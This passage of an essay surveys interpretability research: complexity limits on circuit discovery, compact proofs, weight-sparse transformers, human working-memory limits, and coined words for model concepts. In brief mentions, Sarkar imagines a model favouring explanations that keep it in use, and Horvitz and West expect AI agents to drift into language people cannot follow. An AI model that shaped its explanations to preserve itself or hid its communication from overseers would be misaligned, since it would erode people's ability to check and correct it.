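Developers don't choose weights that way, so the practical question is how hard it is to search an ordinary network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied one of the simplest searches, which checks whether any circuit of at most *u* neurons produces the same output as the whole network. They call the problem local if the circuit must match the network on one given input, and global if it must match on every possible input.

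There are about 4.3 × 10³⁵ ways to choose a circuit of 20 neurons from 512, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to try them all. A faster method would have to skip most of them, as a satellite navigation system finds a short route without trying every road. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no method can do this for all networks in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture that most computer scientists believe.

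Their proof turns the clique problem, which is also hard, into a network. The clique problem is to find *k* people in a group who all know one another. The network has one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. It contains a circuit of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons that reproduces its output exactly when *k* of the people all know one another. When *k* is 4, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast way to find the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly, which nobody has managed in decades of trying.

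Finding a nearly minimal circuit is also difficult. Under the same kind of conjecture, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within, for example, ten neurons of the smallest, or let the user get as close to the smallest as they like by allowing more computing time. A fast randomized method also can't be right with high probability on every network. These results don't rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

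Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to other questions that researchers ask about circuits:

| What to find | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
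| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit for the behaviour | Hard | Hard |
| A circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs but not to another | Fast | Unknown |

The global version of the first question is harder because even checking a guess takes a long time. A circuit proposed for one input needs only a single comparison with the full network. A circuit proposed for all inputs may have to be compared on every one, and a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Researchers can translate the local version into a standard logic puzzle that existing software solves well, but they have no such efficient translation for the global version. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that pass tests on one dataset often fail on other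 inputs.

The fourth question is easy to answer because the circuit need not be the smallest. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes and then put the last one back. The remaining circuit reproduces the output, that neuron is essential to it, and the process takes at most one run per neuron. But many of the other neurons may be unnecessary. A widely used automated method also removes components one at a time, keeping those whose removal makes a big difference. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind, which would explain why the circuits it finds are often useful but larger than necessary.

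### What "worst case" leaves open

These theorems apply to multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of neuron layers without attention heads. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the same difficulty applies to finding circuits of neurons in a transformer. The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers, few inputs or small weights.

But the theorems only rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks built to encode a clique problem. The networks people train may be much easier. Software often solves some other hard problems, such as the logic puzzle above, even though it fails on certain cases. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't match the model. That evidence is fairly weak, because these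 failures may come from poor methods rather than difficult networks.

People also rarely need the smallest circuit. If the smallest has 12 neurons and a search finds one with 20, a person can probably still study the larger one. After the search, someone still has to work out what the 20 neurons do.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

The compact proofs used to test understanding of small models also show how much a short explanation can leave unresolved. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and his team trained 151 transformers, each starting from different random weights, to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer, with one attention head and no feed-forward network. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

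All 151 models work in much the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number five higher than another gets about 480 times as much. This two-sentence explanation covers 151 different sets of weights, which is good evidence that trained networks can have far shorter explanations than the counting argument suggests.

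To find out how much this explanation left out, the researchers used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each model. They devised 102 ways of doing so, some of which relied on the explanation much more than others. Four of them show the pattern:

| How the proof works | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
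| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with cheap approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the model. The second takes about one four-millionth of the compute because the researchers knew enough about the model's structure to skip most inputs. The two proofs that take the least compute rely on the whole explanation, and their guarantees are much weaker, although the models are just as accurate.

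The guarantees weaken because the explanation doesn't quite match the weights. In the part of the model that assigns attention, one pattern ("larger numbers get more") is about 600 times stronger than the next, so the researchers treated everything else as noise. When they simplified each of the matrices behind this pattern separately, they didn't know how the leftover errors combined and had to assume the worst. Such errors usually partly cancel, as false signals in superposition do, so 100 errors of 0.1 typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. In the real model, the worst-case estimate was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

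Gross and his team suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors from simplifying a model don't build up. If so, people could have a short and nearly correct account of what a model does, but no equally short proof that the rest doesn't matter. The researchers did find that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees when the simplification was closer to the real weights. They suggest that future work could assume typical noise instead of the worst case, which would make the guarantee less certain but might keep the computation manageable. They studied only tiny models that do one task, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about those models from the proofs.

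### Training a model to have short explanations

Developers can also change the model instead of the search for an explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's sparsely connected experimental models by training small transformers on Python code and setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

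A zero takes almost no space to describe. Suppose a model has a billion weights and only a million are non-zero. Each non-zero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 for its value, so the whole model takes about 27 million bits. That is about six books' worth of text, compared with more than 3,000 for an ordinary model with the same number of weights.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the model's average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They replaced each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss. When they instead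 removed only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, so the model closes the text with the same kind of mark.

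Another circuit decides whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so the researchers expected the full model to fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted a mistake on new inputs, which few of the labels and circuits in larger models have done.

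Individual weights in these models may also be meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models.

At a fixed total size, sparser models have smaller circuits but are less capable. Larger sparse models can be more capable and have smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. The researchers picked tasks that looked simple, but even in sparse models, each of the three circuits they examined by hand took a researcher about a day.

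Researchers have begun to train sparse models to imitate the internal steps of an ordinary model. If this worked at scale, people could study the sparse copy and keep using the original, but they would first have to show that the two compute in the same way. The results so far are preliminary.

### What a better explainer could change

If the shortest program for a model's function has a billion bits, neither a person nor an AI system can write a perfect explanation in fewer. But a machine can store and search an explanation as long as 26,667 books, so an explanation too long for a person to read may only require more storage and computation from a machine.

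Adolfi and colleagues state that their results on the limits of search cover every method, "involving humans and/or machines". Faster hardware wouldn't help much with an exhaustive search, because each extra neuron doubles the number of possible circuits. A computer 1,000 times faster could cover only about ten more neurons in the same time. A better explainer might still do well on the networks people train, since no theorem shows that those are among the hard cases.

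People or machines could reduce the other obstacles. AI agents might do the work that took Gao and colleagues a day per circuit, and developers could accept a less capable model in exchange for shorter explanations. Nobody has found a short explanation of the noise in the number-comparing models, but no theorem rules one out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that no general procedure can find the best explanation for every model and purpose, partly because the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows. The choice of language changes a description's length by only a fixed amount, but that amount can be large for a human reader. For example, an explanation of the algorithm for modular addition fits on a page if the reader knows trigonometry, but other readers would also need a textbook's worth of background.

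## Whether human cognitive limits set a ceiling

A reader who doesn't know trigonometry can learn it, but study may not overcome every limit. Even if someone found a short and accurate explanation of a leading model, people might be unable to understand it, because a human mind can deal with only a few things at once. The argument runs like this:

1. To comprehend a system fully, a person has to grasp how its parts interact.
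2. A person can hold only a few interacting elements in mind at once.
3. Even the best explanation of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) contains far more interacting elements than that, however much researchers simplify it.
4. So no person can fully comprehend a frontier model.

Psychologists have good evidence that people can hold only a limited amount in mind, and today's explanations of AI systems exceed that limit. The argument is weakest at its first step, because "grasp how its parts interact" can mean two things.

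### How much a person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks for a short time. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to hold in mind as one unit, such as the letters of a familiar word. Miller meant seven as a rough figure. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, brought together a wide range of experiments and argued that there is a real limit of only three to five chunks.

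People often remember more of a list by silently repeating it to themselves. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented this. Participants then recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together. Learning the pairs therefore doubled the number of words they could recall, to about six, without changing the number of chunks.

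The exact number of chunks that working memory can hold is uncertain. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, people tend to recall less from longer lists even when the number of chunks stays the same, perhaps because large chunks sometimes split. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* reports that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit.

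Recalling a list is also a different task from working out how its items affect one another. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested the second task by asking people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. A later study, *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, used similar graphs about buying cakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate fresh chocolate cakes 4 points above frozen ones, but fresh carrot cakes only 1 point above. The effect of freshness then depends on flavour, and the size of this two-way interaction is 4 − 1 = 3. If it is 3 for iced cakes but only 1 for plain ones, there is also a three-way interaction, of 3 − 1 = 2. A two-way interaction takes four bars to draw, and each further variable doubles the number, so a five-way interaction takes 32. Interpreting it correctly requires taking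 all five variables into account.

Halford and colleagues found that accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and that people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. People had the graphs in front of them, so they did not fail because they forgot the data. The researchers concluded that a person can process at most about four variables together. In an article on the study, the University of Queensland (2005) reported that people's confidence also fell, and warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of a task and make the wrong decision.

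Some engineers already treat the limit as a design rule. *An alternative to the black box* limits its decision trees for scheduling jobs to three variables after the first, so that a reader never has to combine more than four.

### People with explanations in front of them

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) tested how well people use if-then rules that explain an AI system's answers. Participants had to work out the system's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the input would make a difference. More complicated explanations slowed them down, and newly defined concepts slowed them more than repeated variables did. A new concept can shorten an explanation by replacing several conditions with one word, but it saves effort only once the reader has learned it.

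*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate New York apartment prices. The model had either two input features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its estimates. People who saw a formula with two features were the best at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This is a problem for using explanations to catch errors, especially since the formula was far simpler than any language model.

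A third study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 single units in nine image models. On each trial, a participant saw example images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. In the easiest version, one new image was among those in the dataset that activated the unit most strongly, and the other was among those that activated it most weakly. People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so someone who knew the answer on 60 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest would get the same score.

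When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. It fell almost to chance when the example images were artificial ones, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Units in newer models were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet, which Cammarata studied under its other name, InceptionV1. Making the models larger didn't help, nor did training them on 400 million images instead of one million.

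These results are weak evidence for a cognitive ceiling. A description of one unit need not contain many interacting elements, so people may have failed because the examples misled them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown how misleading a unit's strongest examples can be. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that other methods of explanation might give different results. All three studies also recruited members of the public online for short sessions, so they provide little evidence about what specialists could learn over years.

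People also overestimate how well they understand things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. The drop was larger for devices than for familiar procedures or the plots of films. A researcher who finds a circuit diagram satisfying may be making the same mistake, so a safer test is whether the researcher can predict what the model will do on new inputs.

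### 79 hours for one token

The 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, by inneratom-ai's count. Someone who spent one second on each neuron would need about 79 hours for a single token and about 40 working years for an answer of 1,000 tokens. One second is hardly enough to read a neuron's label, let alone to work out how one neuron affects another.

Attribution graphs are much shorter, but even Ameisen and colleagues' heavily pruned graph of 27 nodes has about seven times as many elements as a person can hold in mind. It is also far from complete. Probably no current explanation of a frontier model is both complete and small enough to take in at once. A future one might be shorter, and no theorem rules that out for the networks people actually train.

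But the 79 hours measure reading time, whereas the psychological limit is on how much a person can consider at once. People can understand a novel even though it takes many hours to read and contains far more than four words.

### Together or in turn

*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* criticizes how some psychologists rate difficulty when they study how people learn to control unfamiliar simulated systems. They count all of a system's variables or relationships, which the paper argues is misleading because only what a person has to process in parallel adds to the cognitive load. People usually decide on one input at a time.

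The first step of the ceiling argument can be read in the same two ways. If grasping how the parts interact means holding all the interactions in mind at once, then nobody comprehends the MOS 6502 chip either, although its engineers could explain every level of it. Jason Yosinski came close to this demanding reading in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (about 2016), where he said of AlexNet that to have some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers". If a person may instead study the interactions one after another, the conclusion no longer follows from the limit of four. The argument therefore works only on the first reading, which makes almost everything impossible to comprehend.

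Human cognitive limits could still set a ceiling in a narrower sense, because a model might depend on many interactions that can't be split into smaller ones, like those in the experiment by Halford and colleagues. For example, suppose a hall light has five switches, any of which can turn it on or off, and it is on when an odd number of them are up. This is a five-way interaction, because someone who can see only four of the switches has no information about whether the light is on.

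Yet people understand the light, because they know the rule and can count the switches one at a time. The limit therefore matters only where many elements interact and no simple rule describes how. If the light instead followed an arbitrary list of the 32 possible switch positions, a person could look up any position but would have nothing to understand beyond the list itself.

Most of the algorithms that researchers have recovered so far involve interactions among only a few elements at a time. The modular-addition network, for example, multiplies values two at a time and adds up scores from five frequencies, and a person can check each frequency separately. This evidence is encouraging but biased, since researchers are most likely to recover algorithms that people can follow. Nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's behaviour depends on interactions that involve five or more elements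 and follow no simple rule.

### Chunks inside chunks

Experts get around the limit by learning larger chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011) point out in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory* that a chunk can contain other chunks. Strokes form letters, letters form words, words form phrases and phrases form paragraphs. Engineers use the same kind of hierarchy when they treat thousands of transistors as one arithmetic unit.

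A hierarchy of small groups can cover a very large system. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons. If researchers could sort them into groups of four, sort those groups into groups of four, and so on, eleven levels would be enough, and nobody would have to consider more than four things at once. At one minute each, a person could learn all of the roughly 440,000 groups in less than four working years. At one day each, which is how long a single circuit took Gao and colleagues in much simpler models, it would take nearly 1,800. On these assumptions the obstacle is time, which a community of researchers or better tools could reduce.

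Chunking, however, hides how the parts of a chunk relate to each other. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study of how people plan after brain injury, gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. Someone who reads speed off a dial has to deal with one quantity instead of three, but the dial doesn't show how speed would change if the same distance took longer. To work that out, the person has to unpack the chunk. A researcher who treats a group of features as "Texas" likewise no longer sees how those features combine.

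Unpacking works as long as the important interactions happen inside the groups. In Nanda's example, a sensible hierarchy would put the neuron for pointed objects and the neuron for socks in different groups, so someone who unpacked the groups one at a time would never see the plan.

Parts of real systems sometimes interact across boundaries that people expect to separate them. Nautilus describes a 1996 circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. Adrian Thompson of Sussex University produced it with software that shuffled components over thousands of iterations. Several components had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. After several experiments, Thompson found that they affected their neighbours through small electrical disturbances, which human engineers normally guard against. A neat hierarchy can therefore mislead people, but they can still find an interaction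 that no hierarchy would have suggested. Thompson's circuit was small, however, and he knew his account was incomplete because the unconnected parts clearly mattered. A researcher studying a large network may get no such clue.

### Paper, software and colleagues

People can also write things down. The five-way interaction that Halford's participants couldn't interpret takes 31 subtractions on paper, 16 to compare pairs of bars and then 8, 4, 2 and 1 to compare the results. Software could do it instantly. But a person who gets the answer, say 2, may have no idea what it means for someone buying a cake. Writing removes the limit on memory and calculation, but the person still needs a rule or a picture that would lead them to expect the result, as "an odd number of switches" does for the hall light.

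That reply is strong against someone who only follows instructions. It is weaker against good software for exploring a model, since a researcher can use it to see what happens when one feature changes, then form a guess and test it. Each step involves a few elements, and the guess may become the missing rule. Gao and colleagues made this kind of prediction when they inferred from a circuit that the sparse models would make a mistake with long lists of brackets, which they then confirmed.

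Dividing the work among many people raises a different problem, which is that the parts may interact. If 1,000 researchers each understood one part of a model, somebody would still have to check 499,500 pairs of parts for interactions. A group is no better than an individual at understanding a five-way interaction that no rule covers, because a person or a calculation still has to combine all five variables. But most work in a large organisation doesn't require combining knowledge in this way. Engineers who build processors agree on what each module must deliver to the next, so they don't need to know how the neighbouring modules work inside.

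The argument also concludes only that no single person can comprehend a frontier model. Even if that is true, a group might comprehend one, and the working definition of full comprehensibility allows for collective understanding.

### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematicians faced a similar question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. They showed that every map must contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. Checking the arrangements took over 1,000 hours of computer time. People can learn the proof's strategy, but nobody has checked every case by hand.

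In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) objected that mathematicians could not survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning that they could not check every step themselves. They had to trust a computer, much as a scientist trusts an instrument, so he thought the theorem rested partly on experimental evidence. In 2005 Georges Gonthier answered part of the worry with a version of the proof that a general proof-checking program could verify. People then had to trust only the program's small core, which they could read and which other mathematicians used for other proofs.

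This suggests that people could establish something about a whole neural network without reading the whole explanation. They would understand the strategy and let ordinary software check the cases. The compact proofs for small transformers that output the largest of four numbers already work this way.

A computer-checked proof gives confidence that a statement is true, but often little idea of why, which is why many mathematicians would still like a shorter proof of the four-colour theorem. A proof also needs an exact statement, and nobody knows how to write "this model never deceives its users" as an exact statement about the model's weights. Proof by computer therefore helps with the parts of an explanation that people can specify precisely, which so far are small.

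### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a ceiling in much stronger terms. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that an advanced AI system will make some decisions for which no explanation is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible, which he calls unexplainability. By incomprehensibility he means that no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. The two definitions are nearly the same, but the first stresses the system's ability to explain and the second the person's ability to understand.

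Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a neural network that approves mortgages using 100 facts about an applicant. A list of all the facts and weights would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important facts would make the explanation readable, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

In Yampolskiy's example, a network uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a loan, and a short explanation gives only the two main ones. Whether the other 98 could have changed the decision depends on the applicant. Suppose the two main facts put an applicant 20 points above the approval threshold, and the other 98 together can't lower the score by more than 3. Then it is completely accurate to explain the approval by saying that these two facts were enough whatever the others were. Only applicants close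 to the threshold need a longer explanation. Yampolskiy's example shows that a short explanation cannot reproduce the exact score, which is a stricter requirement than explaining the decision.

He supports the general claim with several results from mathematics and computer science. The first is the counting argument about description length, which establishes little about trained networks because training doesn't choose their weights at random.

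Another argument, from Yampolskiy, is that people can never fully understand some other minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This assumes that understanding a system requires a separate mental state for each of the system's states. By that standard, an engineer could not understand a large enough bank of memory chips, even though the chips all work the same way and can be explained in a page or two.

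Yampolskiy also invokes Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof within a given formal system. If every decision corresponds to a true statement about whole numbers and every explanation to a proof, some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that this correspondence need not preserve meaning. A simpler reason to doubt it is that a model produces each output through a finite calculation, and the record of that calculation proves that the input leads to the output. The record may be far too long to survey, but this problem of length is separate from Gödel's theorem.

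Yampolskiy's comparison with simple machines has a similar gap, because it considers only people working without tools. Some theoretical computers cannot recognise patterns that more powerful ones recognise easily, and Yampolskiy thinks people will be similarly limited compared with superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more intelligent than any human. He accepts that with infinite time people would belong to the same class as those systems, but he argues that in practice a machine that can remember a trillion items has unlimited memory compared with a person who can remember seven. That is a fair description of an unaided person, but people with paper and computers are not limited to seven items.

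He also predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ of 250, since no one has ever scored so high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult a concept is. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a score that a normal distribution predicts for about one person in 10²³. The absence of such people follows from how the scale works and isn't evidence about which ideas humans can learn.

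Yampolskiy's remaining argument is an analogy that is harder to dismiss. A parent who tells a five-year-old where babies come from has to simplify, and he expects a wider gap between a superintelligent system and the smartest adult. The child can learn biology later, but adults may have no comparable way to catch up. This is possible, but he asserts that the gap would be impossible to cross and does not derive it from the mathematics. His paper is also about systems that did not exist in 2019, so even if it is right about them, it does not establish that people cannot understand present models.

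### Whether losing the race matters

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, makes a less mathematical argument that explanations cannot keep up with growing models, then argues that this is less of a problem than it seems. Studies show that too much information overwhelms people who use explanations, which puts a ceiling on how much an explanation can contain. As models grow, an explanation of the same size has to leave out more. For example, a 500-word page holds about 24,000 bits. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights holds about 5 million times as many, and one with 80 billion holds about 53 million times as many.

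That ratio overstates how much an explanation loses, because it counts every bit in the weights as something a reader might want to know. If a larger model uses its extra weights to store facts about more towns, an explanation of how it looks up a town doesn't have to get longer. Sarkar has a stronger case when he says that no short explanation can preserve everything that went into a prediction.

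Sarkar gives several reasons not to despair. People routinely accept short explanations of human behaviour, which also comes from a system too complicated to inspect. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" has explained being late without describing brain activity. Such explanations work because the context makes clear what the listener wants to know. The boss wants to know why the employee was late instead of on time, and one cause answers that. Sarkar therefore thinks users of very large models will need ways to specify which part of a decision they are asking about.

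Models can also be useful before anyone can explain them, and even when they are wrong. For centuries astronomers accurately predicted the planets' movements with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Most uses of AI are mundane, such as completing a search query, and people rarely want explanations for them. Explanations also take labour and computing, and customers have tended to prefer a cheaper or better product to one that comes with explanations.

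These points show that people can benefit from models they don't understand, but not that the lack of understanding is harmless when a mistake could be serious. Sarkar acknowledges that one general model may serve both purposes where mistakes are serious and purposes where they are not. The comparison with human explanations also has a weakness, which he partly concedes. People who explain themselves can be mistaken or have an interest in persuading the listener, and he can imagine a very large model learning to favour explanations that keep it in use. A boss who doubts the story about the bus can check the timetable, but checking a model's explanation usually requires the interpretability tools whose limits are in question.

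### A fixed ceiling and a widening gap

Sarkar's image of a race mixes two possibilities. One is a ceiling, a level that people's understanding can never rise above, whatever time and tools they have. The other is a widening gap, in which understanding keeps improving but models become complicated faster. Suppose that people can explain 10 per cent of what a leading model does, that the amount they can explain grows by 50 per cent a year, and that the amount there is to explain doubles every year. After five years they can explain 7.6 times as much as before, but there is 32 times as much to explain, so their share has fallen to about 2.4 per cent. The share falls without any ceiling, and it would start to rise if developers slowed down or interpretability research sped up enough.

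In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the process's steps in time. He leaves open whether the cause lies in the physical world or only in the time and money a closer look would take. If it is only the latter, more time or money would reduce the opacity.

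*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mainly about military uses of AI, separates systems that are opaque because of practical human limits from systems that are opaque in principle. A competent person could understand the workings of the first kind, but there are too many connections to examine. With the second kind, no user or developer may be able to understand the workings. The paper attributes this second kind of opacity to training, which produces part of a system's program without anyone overseeing the result. Training explains why nobody knows the program in advance, but people may still be able to work it out afterward. The modular-addition network's program also came from training, and researchers later recovered most of it.

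Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in the journal *Science* in June 2026 that human understanding is falling further behind AI systems. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports their concern that AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. The results stay visible, but the mechanisms behind them become harder to explain. Horvitz and West also expect AI agents that communicate with one another to drift away from language that people can follow. Systems that interact with someone for a long time also build a more detailed picture of that person's preferences and fears, so people may understand AI systems less even as those systems gather more information about them.

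Horvitz and West argue that partial understanding is useful if it helps people catch risks early, so they do not ask for an understanding of every parameter. A case described in Nautilus supports them. A medical centre in Pittsburgh compared several programs that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another program produced readable rules, including one to send home patients who also had asthma. Those patients had done well in the data only because the hospital always put them in intensive care. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but doctors who read that single rule could see the danger while holding no more than a few facts in mind.

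Horvitz and West's concern about the future is a judgement rather than a measurement, and others may reasonably dispute it. They also raise a possibility unrelated to cognitive limits: people may gradually lose interest in understanding AI. If that happened, the gap would widen even for models that people could have understood.

One way to tell whether human understanding has reached a ceiling or is only lagging behind newer models is to keep the model fixed and see whether understanding levels off. The 2023 and 2026 audits of GPT-2 XL's neurons come closest to this test, although they used different standards and a neuron's meaning is a small part of an explanation. The 2026 result was much higher, and nobody has reported that progress on this model has stopped, as it eventually would if people had reached a ceiling. Leading models grew enormously over the same years, so people could have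 been learning more about GPT-2 XL while falling further behind the systems in use.

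## Concepts that people do not yet have

People can also fail to understand part of a model because it uses a concept they have no word for. The obstacle is vocabulary rather than how much a mind can hold at once, and the concept may be quite simple. Before English had the word "doomscrolling", for example, anyone could have understood the habit after a sentence of explanation. Other concepts take long practice to learn, and there may be some that people could not learn with any amount of practice. People could understand the first kind once it was named and the second once it was taught, so only the third would limit what they can comprehend.

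### A feeling without a name

Cammarata's essay, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it, describes a neuron that responds to the righteous feeling of finding that a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most people will recognise it from the description. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues of this kind are among the most common his team has found. Mowshowitz compares these neurons to German compound words.

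Image models contain unnamed concepts too. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a particular pose, whether the object in that pose is a car, a dog or something else. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before. People tend to describe a neuron by listing the objects that activate it, so he suggests trying to describe it without groups of nouns.

People can test this description like any other, by writing stories with and without the feeling, but they have no short way to refer to the concept. If a circuit had 20 such neurons and each description took 15 words, listing the parts would take 300 words. Naming each concept would shorten the list and let people treat each description as one chunk.

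### Coining words for people and models

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for people and models to share. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even a concept both seem to have, such as "high-quality code", will differ on close inspection. They also think words encourage a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be needed, while "thing" is too general to tell anyone much. They compare a complete map of a network's circuits to the word for the chairs, and tests of its outputs alone to "thing".

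One objection is that existing language can describe any concept, if necessary at length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but reply that someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. A coined word makes it easier to ask questions about a concept, but people still have to find the answers.

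A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add a new token and train only its embedding, using examples of responses that do and don't show the concept. All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the new token.

In one early experiment, researchers trained a new word to represent variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model strongly favoured 5 and 7. After 100 guesses, it had about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number, compared with 69 per cent after ten random guesses. Adding the new word to the prompt made the model's guesses much more varied.

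That word conveyed a human concept to the model. To convey one of the model's concepts to people, the researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma itself rated highest and lowest. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, and refused when asked for one that was "extremely not" good. The refusal gave people a clue to Gemma's standard, since Gemma often rates refusals lowest. The evidence is modest, because Gemma rated the two kinds of response 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average.

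Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts, such as flattery and short answers, and then asked the model what the words meant. To check its answers, they replaced the coined word in the prompt with the model's description of it and measured how much of the effect remained. They call this plug-in evaluation. If *b* is the model's usual score on some measure, *t* is the score of the training examples and *x* is the score with the description in the prompt, the description closes this share of the gap:

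(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

The model gave "lack" as one synonym for a coined word that produced single-sentence answers. This makes little sense to a person, but asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65 per cent of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. It also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. On average over the seven concepts, the coined words closed 92 per cent of the gap, long descriptions 83 per cent and the best single-word synonyms 39 per cent.

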